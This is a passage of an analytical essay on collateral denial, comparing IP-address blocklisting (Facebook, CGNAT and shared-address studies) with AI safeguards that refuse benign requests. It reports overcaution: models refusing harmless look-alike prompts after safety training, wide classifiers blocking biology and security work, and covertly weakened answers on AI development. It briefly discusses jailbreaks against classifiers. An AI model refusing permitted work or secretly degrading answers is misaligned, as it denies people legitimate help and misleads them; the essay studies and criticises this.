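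On IPv4, blocking every address with an abusive account catches about two thirds of abusive accounts but also blocks more than a quarter of benign users. Blocking only addresses where at least 10% of accounts are abusive cuts the number of benign users blocked by a factor of about 170, but it misses more than nine in ten abusive accounts. Most abusers on IPv4 share an address with many benign users, which keeps the abusive share below 10%. Of the IPv4 addresses with an abusive account, 73% also had more than ten benign users that day, and only 3.4% had none.

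IPv6 addresses are much less crowded. On a given day, 95% had a single user, compared with a third of IPv4 addresses, and 63% of the IPv6 addresses with an abusive account had no benign users. Most of the harm from the any-abuse rule came from a few IPv6 addresses with very large numbers of users. A 10% threshold avoids those addresses, which cuts the false-positive rate from 0.9% to 0.01% while lowering the catch rate only from 14.3% to 13.0%. Nearly all the IPv6 addresses with more than 10,000 users belonged to AT&T Mobility, an American mobile network, and had a recognisable format.

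Blocking full IPv6 addresses never catches more than about one abuser in seven, because people's IPv6 addresses change so often. Blocking the surrounding /64 catches more, since a device that changes address usually stays within the same /64, but other people may be in that /64 too. The strictest rule, which blocked only where every account was abusive, did worse with a /64 than with a full address, because benign users often appeared in a /64 the day after all its accounts had been abusive. The better unit therefore depends on how many false positives an operator will tolerate.

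Facebook detected the vast majority of the abusive accounts in the data within a day of their becoming active, so few were left for a block to catch the next day. A service with slower detection might see different rates. Blocking an address may not lock a benign user out completely, since 63% of IPv4 users had more than one IPv4 address during the day and might have got through on another.

The 10% rules also require an operator to know how many accounts use each address. Facebook knows this for its own users, but a typical mail server or small website does not. A blocklist entry normally records that someone saw abuse from an address, but not how many other people use it. In that respect an ordinary blocklist is closer to the any-abuse rule, and real listings often last longer than the single day in the simulation.

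### A million users

The percentages are easier to judge as numbers of people. Suppose a service has one million users, of whom 1% (10,000) are abusive and 990,000 are benign. Assume that the rates from Facebook carry over to this service and that everyone connects with the kind of address in question. With catch rate c, false-positive rate f and abusive share b, the number of benign users hit for each abuser caught is

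f(1 − b) / (cb).

For the broad IPv4 rule this is (0.271 × 990,000) / (0.658 × 10,000), or about 41. The same calculation for the other rules gives:

| Rule | Abusers caught | Benign users hit | Benign users hit per abuser caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IPv4, any abuse | 6,580 | 268,290 | 41 |
| IPv4, over 10% | 970 | 1,584 | 1.6 |
| IPv6 /64, any abuse | 2,120 | 8,910 | 4.2 |
| IPv6 /64, over 10% | 1,980 | 1,980 | 1.0 |
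| Full IPv6 address, any abuse | 1,430 | 8,910 | 6.2 |
| Full IPv6 address, over 10% | 1,300 | 99 | 0.08 |

Switching from the 10% rule for IPv4 to blocking on any abuse would catch another 5,610 abusers and hit another 266,706 benign users, about 48 for each additional abuser. Blocking full IPv6 addresses at the 10% threshold hits fewer than one benign user for every ten abusers caught, but it leaves 8,700 abusers to other defences. Which of these is acceptable depends on how much damage an abuser does and how much a denial harms a benign user.

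The ratios get worse as abuse gets rarer. If only 0.1% of users were abusive and the rates stayed the same, the broad IPv4 rule would hit about 411 benign users per abuser caught, and the 10% rule about 16.

The weakest part of the example is its assumption that the rates would stay the same, since they probably would not stay exactly the same. Facebook had more than 1.7 billion daily users, so a crowded address was very likely to have at least one abusive Facebook account on it. A service with a million users around the world would see abuse from fewer addresses, so the broad rule would hit a smaller share of its benign users, but it would probably also catch a smaller share of its abusers. The figure of 41 is best read as a rough estimate.

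### How Cloudflare recognises a CGNAT

Operators who can't count accounts could still treat an address more carefully if they knew many people shared it. Internet providers seldom announce which of their addresses are behind a CGNAT, so Giotsas and Fayed trained a classifier to recognise these addresses from their traffic.

In *An Internet-wide view of large-scale IP Sharing*, Giotsas, Fayed and colleagues first collected addresses whose type they could establish. They ran traceroute, which lists the machines a connection passes through, from more than 9,000 RIPE Atlas devices. The address block 100.64.0.0/10 is reserved for use inside provider networks that share addresses, so if one of its addresses appears between a customer's router and the public internet, the customer is probably behind a CGNAT. The researchers also searched the names that providers give their addresses for terms such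 as "cgnat", and checked customer and market reports to confirm that those providers used the technology. To find VPN addresses, they used public directories and subscribed to several services to see which addresses their connections came from. The collection had about 216,000 CGNAT addresses, 179,000 VPN and proxy addresses, and 879,000 addresses that belonged to single subscribers.

The classifier relies mainly on how varied an address's traffic is. A hijacked server can send as many requests as a thousand households, but its requests tend to look alike, while the households use many different browsers and devices and visit unrelated websites. The classifier also uses port numbers, timing and the number of requests, and it measures all of these features for both the address and its /24. The /24 measurements were especially informative because providers usually put CGNATs on large blocks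 of neighbouring addresses, while VPN addresses are more scattered.

On addresses from ranges it had not seen in training, the classifier was right 98% of the time. Giotsas and colleagues also report 96% accuracy on separate data from proxies and a mobile broadband provider. Most of its mistakes were VPN or proxy addresses that it mistook for CGNATs. Outside databases had flagged the shared addresses of one engineer's customers as VPNs, and the engineer, in a reply to Miller, suspected that blocking systems could not tell the two apart. Cloudflare's results suggest that a company with enough traffic usually can, but a small website sees too few visitors from each address to measure their variety.

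Providers may also be able to report directly how their customers share addresses. *Publishing End-Site Prefix Lengths* (Gasser, 2026) sets out a standard format for stating how a provider divides its addresses among customers. An example from the address-data company IPinfo lists 4,000 customers sharing a /24. It is not yet clear how many providers will publish this information.

### Rate limits punish crowded addresses

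Once Cloudflare could recognise CGNATs, it found that websites using its services had rate-limited CGNAT addresses three times as often as other addresses. A rate limit caps how many requests a website accepts from an address in a given period. Suppose the cap is 100 requests a minute and an ordinary visitor sends two. A family of four stays below the cap, but 256 visitors sharing a CGNAT address exceed it with 512 requests a minute, even if they are all behaving normally.

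Bots don't explain the difference, since Cloudflare's systems labelled an average of 7% of requests from CGNAT addresses as automated, compared with 13.1% from other addresses. The medians were almost identical, at 4.8% and 4.7%. The averages differed because some unshared addresses sent only bot traffic, while bots made up less than 15% of requests from most CGNAT addresses.

But a website that counts bad requests per address may still see more of them from a CGNAT address. Giotsas and colleagues found that CGNAT addresses sent 16 times as many requests as unshared ones. As a rough guide, multiplying the averages suggests that a CGNAT address sends eight or nine times as many bot requests as an unshared one. An operator looking at that total could easily conclude that the address was unusually dangerous, though the total is high only because the address sends so many requests overall.

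Cloudflare reported the rate-limiting result as a ratio, without saying how often either kind of address was limited, so we can't calculate how many people were affected. A rate limit is also usually milder than a block, because the address can connect again when the period ends. The bot rates come from Cloudflare's own detector, which could make different mistakes on the two kinds of address. Even so, the result is direct evidence that websites treat people worse because of how their provider assigns addresses.

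### Why Africa and parts of Asia bear more of the harm

*Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (Hsu, Pearce and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large measurement, uses logs from a large content delivery network, a company whose servers deliver web pages for other sites. In July 2025, 41% of the network's IPv4 requests came from heavily shared addresses, which made up 1.6% of the active addresses.

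The researchers identified those addresses from the shape of their traffic over three weekdays. One household's requests rise and fall irregularly, while those of a large group form a smooth curve that repeats each day. The researchers broke each address's hourly request counts into regular waves. They called an address "massively shared" if its strongest wave repeated every 24 hours and its three strongest together accounted for more than 70% of the variation. To estimate how many subscribers such an address has, they combined the traffic of addresses known to serve one household each. The combined traffic passed the test once it included between 45 and 160 households, depending on the country, so a massively shared address generally has at least 50 to 100 subscribers.

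The test wrongly passes some addresses. In ranges that should have had one subscriber per address, up to 2% of addresses passed, although some of those may have been offices or public Wi-Fi. The 1.6% worldwide figure is uncertain because it is about the same size as this possible error. The 41% figure is more reliable because mislabelled households would add little traffic.

Address sharing varies widely by region. Among consumer internet providers, massively shared addresses produced 54% of IPv4 traffic in Asia, 51% in Africa and 50% in South America, compared with 29% in North America, 23% in Europe and 20% in Oceania. Some countries are far above their region's average, such as Somalia, where 62% of active addresses were massively shared and produced 97% of the traffic. A website that blocks a random active address in Somalia will probably cut off dozens of subscribers or more, while the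 same block in a country where most households have their own address will usually affect one family.

The causes include the uneven allocation of IPv4 addresses and the importance of mobile phones, whose networks commonly share addresses. Mobile connections accounted for 66% of massively shared traffic from African internet providers. In Nigeria, 83% of IPv4 traffic came from massively shared addresses, and 92% of that was mobile. Giotsas and Fayed also found more distinct browsers and apps per CGNAT address in Africa than on other continents, which suggests that African CGNATs are more crowded as well as more common.

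People in Africa are also less able to avoid the problem by using IPv6. In most regions, about half of the massively shared IPv4 traffic came from networks whose customers also had IPv6. In Africa the share was below 20%, and 79% of the leading providers that Hsu and colleagues examined there showed no working IPv6. A website that adopted Li and Freeman's precise IPv6 rule could still have only its IPv4 rules to apply to most African visitors.

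This is strong evidence that Africans and many Asians are more exposed to collateral denial, but these studies do not include counts of the people blocked in each country. Greater exposure would not lead to more harm if websites treated crowded addresses more gently. Cloudflare's rate-limiting result suggests that websites treat them more harshly, although Cloudflare did not break the result down by country.

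The share of IPv4 traffic from massively shared addresses rose from 36% in January 2024 to 45% in October 2025. Among consumer providers, it rose by 11 percentage points in Asia and almost 9 in Africa, but by less than 1 in Europe. Li and Freeman found in 2020 that a broad IPv4 rule would hit 27.1% of benign users, and the same rule would probably hit more of them now.

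## Why AI providers block whole subjects

An AI provider usually knows little about the person asking a question, so its safeguards rely mainly on the request's wording and subject. Safety training can unintentionally lead a model to refuse benign requests because they contain harmless words that often appear in harmful ones. A provider can also deliberately set a separate classifier to block most of a subject, knowing that many of the people it stops are harmless.

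### Refusals learned from wording

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example of "How to kill a Python process", a question about stopping a program that a safety-trained model may refuse because it looks like a request to kill something. To find out why this happens, they trained three small open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with helpful answers and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. The two larger models came to refuse more than 90% of harmful prompts, and the smallest more than 75%, but refusals of harmless look-alikes also rose above 20%.

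Training on a harmful prompt x adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that a refusal becomes more likely. The same adjustment affects the answer to any other prompt x′, roughly in proportion to how similar the model treats the two as being:

change in P(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x).

K measures how much two prompts, x and x′, depend on the same weights. When K is large, a change that makes the model refuse x also makes it refuse x′. Lu and colleagues tracked K for 25 harmful prompts, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. K between the harmful prompts and the look-alikes started high and stayed high, so the training raised refusals of both without teaching the model to tell them apart. This is a little like blocklisting a /24 because of one spammer, except that nobody chose how broad the refusals would be.

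A model can also learn to associate refusal with the harmless parts of a harmful prompt. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help creating a fake testimonial video. A model trained to refuse this may come to associate refusal with "Can you help me" and "create a video" as well as with the deception. To test this, the researchers had another model remove the harmful part of each training prompt and keep the rest. Instructions for breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents, for instance, became instructions for opening one legally.

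A version of Llama 3 whose earlier safety training had been removed initially refused about 4% of these cleaned-up prompts. After training that gave refusal examples a fifth of the total weight, it refused 71%. When the researchers reworded the prompts to be much less like the originals, it refused 45%.

In another of their tests, safety training led the same model to refuse 96% of school maths problems, none of which it had refused before. That training included about 22,000 ordinary requests with helpful answers. Replacing them with 248 harmless requests modelled on the harmful ones cut refusals of maths problems to 1%, though the model then refused somewhat fewer harmful requests. The experiment exaggerates the problem, since no provider would release a model that refused to do arithmetic, but it is good evidence about the cause.

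The wording of the refusals matters too. Answers in safety training data often open with a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then give a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, and changed only the form of the refusals. Each range below covers two test sets, for the model Llama-3.1-8B:

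| Refusals in the training data | Harmless look-alikes answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stock sentence, then a reason | 39–41% | 2% |
| One of 15 differently worded sentences, then a reason | 55% | 2% |
| Reason only | 60–71% | 2–6% |
| Reason only, naming what the user asked for | 72–80% | 4–5% |

When someone asked how to blow up a balloon, the model trained with the stock sentence apologised and said it couldn't help with anything that might cause harm, while the model trained on reasons alone explained how to inflate one. However, without the stock sentence, the model complied with a slightly larger number of harmful requests on one of the test sets.

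Kim and Kim think that a stock sentence makes a model more likely to rely on superficial cues. The apology is only part of the problem, because opening every refusal with "Thank you for asking!" also reduced the share of look-alikes answered, to 44–46%. They also tried adding the stock sentence only to training examples whose prompts contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. The share also fell for each of the other four words they tried. But the share of harmless questions about money that the model answered fell from 60% to 42% even when the stock sentence was attached to a different word, so the associations are less specific than Kim and Kim suggest.

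The link between apologising and refusing may predate safety training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes tests on a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. When its answer began with "I'm sorry", it refused harmless requests, such as one to stop a Python process, as well as harmful ones.

Most of this evidence comes from small open models and may not apply to the largest commercial ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model itself very rarely refused benign prompts in tests of its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, says they should be exceptionally helpful as well as honest and thoughtful. It says that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe" and that the risks of too much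 caution are as real as the risks of causing harm, but accepts that refusing is sometimes justified despite its downsides.

The constitution applies to the model and not to the classifiers, which can still block an answer that the model would have given.

### A classifier set wide on purpose

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, which was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of approved organisations. Anthropic said in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that Fable 5 would pass most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons.

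The wide block came from a large safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin was much larger than in any earlier launch, and a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. A classifier makes mistakes near its boundary, so moving the boundary further into the benign range lets fewer harmful requests through.

The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get past a model's safeguards. Most jailbreaks unlock only a narrow behaviour, so one that gets slightly past the boundary will probably reach only harmless material. A range block similarly protects a mail server from a spammer who moves to the next address.

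Anthropic's first reason for such a wide block was that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for replacing world-leading experts in developing new weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists outperformed all three teams with plant disease specialists. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The task was defensive, and six teams are too few for a reliable comparison, but a model that can make up for a defender's missing expertise might do the same for an attacker.

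The second reason was that intent is hard to judge. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Someone planning an attack can ask the same questions as a drug researcher and describe the work the same way. A classifier that receives only the conversation may have no evidence to distinguish them, much as a mail server that receives only a shared IP address can't distinguish the spammer from the other people using it.

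The third reason was that waiting for a narrower classifier would have delayed the model's release to everyone by weeks or months. According to the system card, Anthropic put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner.

This argument has some force. A biologist whose question went to Opus 4.8 still got an answer from the best Claude model that had been generally available the day before. The block withheld an improvement, whereas a customer behind a newly listed IP address loses a service that used to work. But Anthropic chose the launch date and had a commercial interest in launching early. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the launch. Anthropic gained from the early launch, while much of the harm from the imprecise classifier fell on biologists.

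The classifier also does nothing against an attacker who steals the model. Anthropic thought that a highly sophisticated, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of reaching the unprotected biological capabilities if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights. The wide block therefore mainly defends against people who would misuse the public product. These could include serious attackers, although the most capable ones have other ways to get the capabilities.

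### Where the line falls in cybersecurity

Anthropic did not try to block all of cybersecurity. In a post published after it restored access to Fable 5 in July, Anthropic sorted requests into four classes:

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (trying to break into a system to test its security), developing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
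| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, writing secure code, analysing malware, education | Allow, though the safety margin will catch some |

Prohibited requests help attackers much more than defenders, although Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques. High-risk requests are part of security professionals' daily work. Whether they are legitimate depends on who is doing the work and whether the system's owner has authorised it, which the classifier often can't establish. Fable 5 therefore refuses hired testers as well as criminals.

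Anthropic tries to block Fable 5 from finding software flaws only when other models would miss them. If many widely available models can find a flaw, an attacker gains little from Fable 5, while blocking it deprives defenders of a useful tool. If Anthropic follows this rule consistently, it will block less as competing models improve.

Anthropic didn't follow the rule closely in June. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws, and the US government placed export controls on the model in response. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and concluded that the method gave access only to routine defensive work. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the method in more than 99% of cases, and said the classifier would flag more benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

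Debugging is in the class Anthropic does not intend to block at all. Outside pressure seems to have widened the block beyond what the company's own risk assessment called for.

### The complaints and Anthropic's replies

In April 2026, SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* counted more than 30 complaints that month about an earlier model, Opus 4.7, from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The blocked content included structural biology, cybersecurity teaching material, ordinary software discussions and prompts in Russian. Some users said the system had failed to recognise exemptions Anthropic had already granted for security work. The count of complaints doesn't show how common the problem was, because most users who hit a block probably never report it.

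Other companies that sold access to the model also received complaints. In a forum thread titled *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, a reply that appears to come from staff at Cursor, a code editor, called the new filters noticeably stricter than those on Opus 4.6. It said many users were seeing false positives on legitimate code and suggested switching to another model. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it said that experience with the model's safeguards would help it prepare for a broad release of stronger models. This was a reasonable way to learn, but it meant testing the safeguards on paying customers.

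Users began complaining about Fable 5 within a day of its launch. Claburn (2026) collected several complaints in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8 on the first message of essentially every session, including one whose only message was "hello!". Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, said that the word "cancer" alone set off the biology safeguards. Another user could not get help editing a résumé for a job as an application security architect.

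The critics' best argument is that many of the users blocked work on preventing the harms that Anthropic fears. Disease modellers help prepare for epidemics, and security architects protect software from attack. They need to ask about dangerous subjects more often than other people do, so a block on the subject affects them most. A block may also weaken defences if attackers turn to other tools while defenders wait.

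Benchmark scores also provide evidence that doesn't rely on complaints. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, a standard academic test of what models know about graduate-level science, but only 56% when its safeguards interfered.

Anthropic had warned at launch that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said it accepted this to make the model's other abilities widely available. After the complaints, a spokesperson told Claburn that the company had made the safeguards too stringent and was working to reduce false positives in biology. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

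The safety margin is a good explanation for blocking a student's question about toxins, which is close to questions that could help an attacker, but it doesn't explain a block on "hello!". Famulare reports that no text from files or tools was present that could have triggered the block, so it looks like a plain error. An operator with a deliberately wide margin may be slow to notice such errors because it already expects to block many benign requests.

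Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier in August and promised trusted access for researchers, but it has not opened the whole subject. In October, its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* still advised against using Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1, for professional biology research or drug development. It also told people doing routine security work to expect frequent fallbacks.

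### The hidden limits on AI development

Anthropic limited Claude Fable 5's help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, and at first hid these limits from users. The original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), said that Anthropic would weaken the model's answers by altering the prompt, the model's internal activity or a small part of its weights. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

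Anthropic was concerned that Fable 5 might help other developers build powerful systems without adequate safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but the company argued that technical limits would hold back the developers most willing to break those terms.

Critics objected to both the secrecy and the restriction itself. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was obstructing elsewhere, which would increase its lead. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* accepted that Anthropic had legitimate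 reasons for the restriction, even if some were competitive, but called the secrecy a serious mistake.

When Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible, it explained why it had hidden them (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). The company said that users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false positives. The company warned that users might see more false positives after the change.

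There was a trade-off between openness and precision, and Anthropic's original choice may well have affected fewer people, but nobody outside the company could check that. A researcher whose benign request set off a hidden limit would get a poor answer and might spend days building on it, with no reason to report a mistake. When a blocklist stops an email, the sender usually gets a bounce message, but the only notice of these limits was a passage in a 319-page document.

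The restriction still applied in October to work such as distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

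## How many benign requests AI safeguards block

A website that blocks an IP address seldom knows how many people are behind it. An AI provider can count more easily, because its safeguards run on every request and it can record each block. Anthropic has published several figures since 2025, but they measure different things. Some are shares of traffic, conversations or sessions, and the most reassuring are shares of test questions. None of the classifier figures is a share of users, so they can't show how many people the safeguards block.

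### Requests, conversations and sessions

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early system of classifiers that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A prototype had withstood an estimated 3,000 hours of attempted jailbreaks but refused too many harmless queries. Anthropic tested an improved version on 5,000 conversations sampled at random from its consumer service. The refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, or about 19 more conversations. The difference was not statistically significant, so the sample was too small to show whether the classifiers had added any refusals.

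In January 2026, the next generation of these classifiers refused 0.05% of production traffic, or one request in 2,000. That is about a seventh of the earlier figure, but the two aren't directly comparable. The earlier figure is the increase over the model's own refusals, measured in conversations, while the 0.05% is the system's refusal rate on its traffic, including any correct refusals.

When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This is much higher than 0.05%, partly because a session can contain many requests and counts as interrupted if the safeguards stop any of them. The new classifiers also covered most of biology and much of cybersecurity. Anthropic attributed the figure to "early data", which presumably came from its own staff and from customers with early access, whose requests may have differed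 from the public's.

Developers who count blocks in their own products can easily miss some. Heloir Yan points out in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a refused request comes back to the developer's program marked as a success, with the refusal inside it. A program that logs only errors would not record the refusal.

Anthropic's later figures are mostly relative. In August, Anthropic reported that a narrower biology classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Kelly writes in *Claude Fable 5.1*, a post on the blog of a company that sells monitoring software for AI agents, that Anthropic told Claude Code users in September to expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards than from Fable 5's. An intervention is a single interruption, so one session can have several. Calculating a current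 rate from either percentage requires knowing the earlier rate.

Kelly also quotes OpenAI's September post about its Astra model, which warned that the safeguards "may occasionally flag legitimate activity" and could stop long-running tasks that had no direct connection to cybersecurity. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends. "Occasionally" is too vague to compare with Anthropic's percentages.

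### Which blocks count as mistakes

All of these figures depend on what the provider counts as a mistake. In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic uses "false positives" to mean blocks on activities it did not intend to block. Anthropic intends to block penetration testing, so it does not count a block on a hired tester as a false positive, even though the tester has done nothing wrong.

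The company can also change the number of false positives by changing its rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Anthropic had largely blocked on Fable 5. It is still not allowed to look for them in compiled programs, because Anthropic considers that more often an attacker's technique. Blocking a request to check source code therefore became a false positive, although it had been a correct block under the old rule. Some of the 60% fall in interventions probably came from this change rather than from the classifier getting better at distinguishing harmful requests from benign ones.

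Anthropic also gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model was more capable. It still expected the model's safeguards to produce significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but to trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5.

### Small rates in long sessions

A low rate per request can still interrupt a lot of work. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of benign requests, and each request in a session has the same independent chance of a block. The chance that a session of n requests has at least one is

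1 − (1 − 0.0005)^n.

| Requests in the session | Chance of at least one block |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 39% |

Someone who asks a chatbot one question a day would be blocked about once every five and a half years. A programmer whose AI agent sends a request each time it reads a file or runs a command could reach 1,000 requests on one large task, and blocks would interrupt more than a third of such tasks.

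The result for 100 requests is close to Anthropic's launch figure, but this doesn't show that Fable 5 blocked 0.05% of requests, because Anthropic's launch post did not give the length of a typical session. If sessions had only 10 requests each, a session rate of 5% would mean about 0.5% of requests were blocked.

The assumption that blocks are independent is also doubtful. Someone working on a gene therapy sends one related request after another, so blocks probably cluster in certain sessions. The same number of blocks would then affect fewer sessions but disrupt each one more. Because the Claude apps stay with the weaker model after a block, one recorded fallback can also mean dozens of answers from a model the user didn't choose.

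### Why most blocked requests may be harmless

Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest. The share of harmful requests is a guess. The catch rate is roughly what Anthropic found in 2025, when its classifiers let through 4.4% of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts.

Out of 10 million requests, 100 are harmful and the classifier catches 95 of them. It also blocks 0.05% of the other 9,999,900, which is about 5,000. Precision is therefore

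95 / (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%.

About 53 benign requests are blocked for each harmful one. The answer depends heavily on the guess:

| Share of requests that are harmful | Harmful requests blocked | Benign requests blocked | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10,000 | 950 | 5,000 | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9 or 10 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

The January system refused 0.05% of requests, which limits how common harmful requests can have been. If it caught 95% of them, they made up at most about 1 in 1,900 requests, because any more would have pushed correct refusals alone above 0.05%. They could have been more common only if the system missed more of them than the tests suggest.

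The ratio of 53 to 1 is similar to the 41 benign users blocked for each abuser when a service blocks every IPv4 address with any abuse. But the classifier stops only one request, while the address block shuts a person out for at least a day. A provider that banned people for a single blocked request would lose that advantage, and at a precision of 2%, nearly everyone it banned would be innocent.

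### Tests made of harmless questions

Researchers who can't see a provider's traffic can still send a model harmless questions that look dangerous and count the refusals. Three commonly used benchmarks work this way.

XSTest has 250 handwritten safe prompts of ten types. One type uses words with a second, violent meaning, as in the question about killing a Python process. The benchmark also has 200 unsafe prompts, so that a model can't do well by answering everything.

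OR-Bench is much larger, with about 80,000 prompts, because language models wrote them. A model rewrote harmful requests into harmless ones that still sound alarming. Other models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe, and those voted unsafe were removed. A harder set of about 1,000 contains prompts that several leading models had refused.

FalseReject has 16,000 prompts in 44 categories. Language models also generated these prompts, working against one another to produce questions that sound toxic but have an innocent reading. The dataset includes suitable answers, so developers can use it to train models as well as test them.

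Using models to write and check the prompts makes a large benchmark affordable, but the benchmark then relies on those models to classify prompts as harmless. If they misclassify a dangerous request as harmless, the benchmark penalises any model that rightly refuses it.

Measuring false refusals also requires deciding whether an answer is a refusal. In *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested a method that makes a model more cautious only when the conversation seems risky. To check that it didn't make models refuse too much, they measured false refusals on XSTest and FalseReject in two ways. They used string matching, which looks for set phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't", and they had a language model judge the answers.

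String matching takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it can count an answer that apologises and then helps as a refusal. It can also miss a refusal that contains no stock phrase. Missing such refusals would have been a serious flaw in Kim and Kim's experiment, where some models learned to refuse by giving only a reason. A judge model can handle both cases, though it can also make mistakes, and partial answers are hard to classify with either method.

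Anthropic runs a similar test on its own models. It uses prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages, some of them benign but sensitive and others harmful. Its results for four models in September 2026 were:

| Model | Benign refused, no system prompt | Benign refused, Claude.ai | Harmful handled safely, no system prompt | Harmful handled safely, Claude.ai |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
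| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

Claude.ai's system prompt, the instructions Anthropic puts before every conversation, cut Fable 5.1's rate of unsafe responses to harmful prompts from 5.33% to 0.47%, but with it the model refused about one benign prompt in 300. All four models refuse far less than the small model in Kim and Kim's experiment, which answered only about 40% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones after conventional refusal training. The size of the gap is uncertain because the prompts differed, but over-refusal by the model itself now seems to be a minor problem at Anthropic.

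These rates leave out the part of the system that causes most of the trouble. Anthropic ran the tests without the additional safeguards that it uses in its products, including the classifiers. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of benign prompts under these conditions. Yet with its safeguards on, its GPQA Diamond score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, as *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reported. If the testers marked every blocked question wrong, and Fable 5 would have done as well on those as on the others, the safeguards blocked about 40% of the questions:

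1 − 55.56 / 93.18 ≈ 0.40.

Including the classifiers still wouldn't turn a benchmark score into a real-world rate. The overall rate of false refusals is

R = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + …,

where each s is the share of benign requests of a certain kind and each r is the refusal rate for that kind. A benchmark measures r for the kinds of prompt it contains, and its designers choose those prompts because models find them difficult. It has no information about s. If a model refuses 20% of alarming-sounding prompts, and they make up 1% of what people ask, they add 0.2 percentage points to the overall rate. If they make up 0.01%, they add 0.002 points.

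Benchmarks also use mostly short, single questions, which can't test how a classifier in a real product may react to a file that an agent opened an hour into a task. The benchmarks are most useful for comparing two versions of a model, such as before and after a change in its training.

### Who gets blocked

An average can hide a group that gets no service at all. Imagine a provider that handles 10 million requests a day, of which virologists send 5,000. If its classifier blocks every request from a virologist and none from anyone else, the overall rate is

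5,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.05%.

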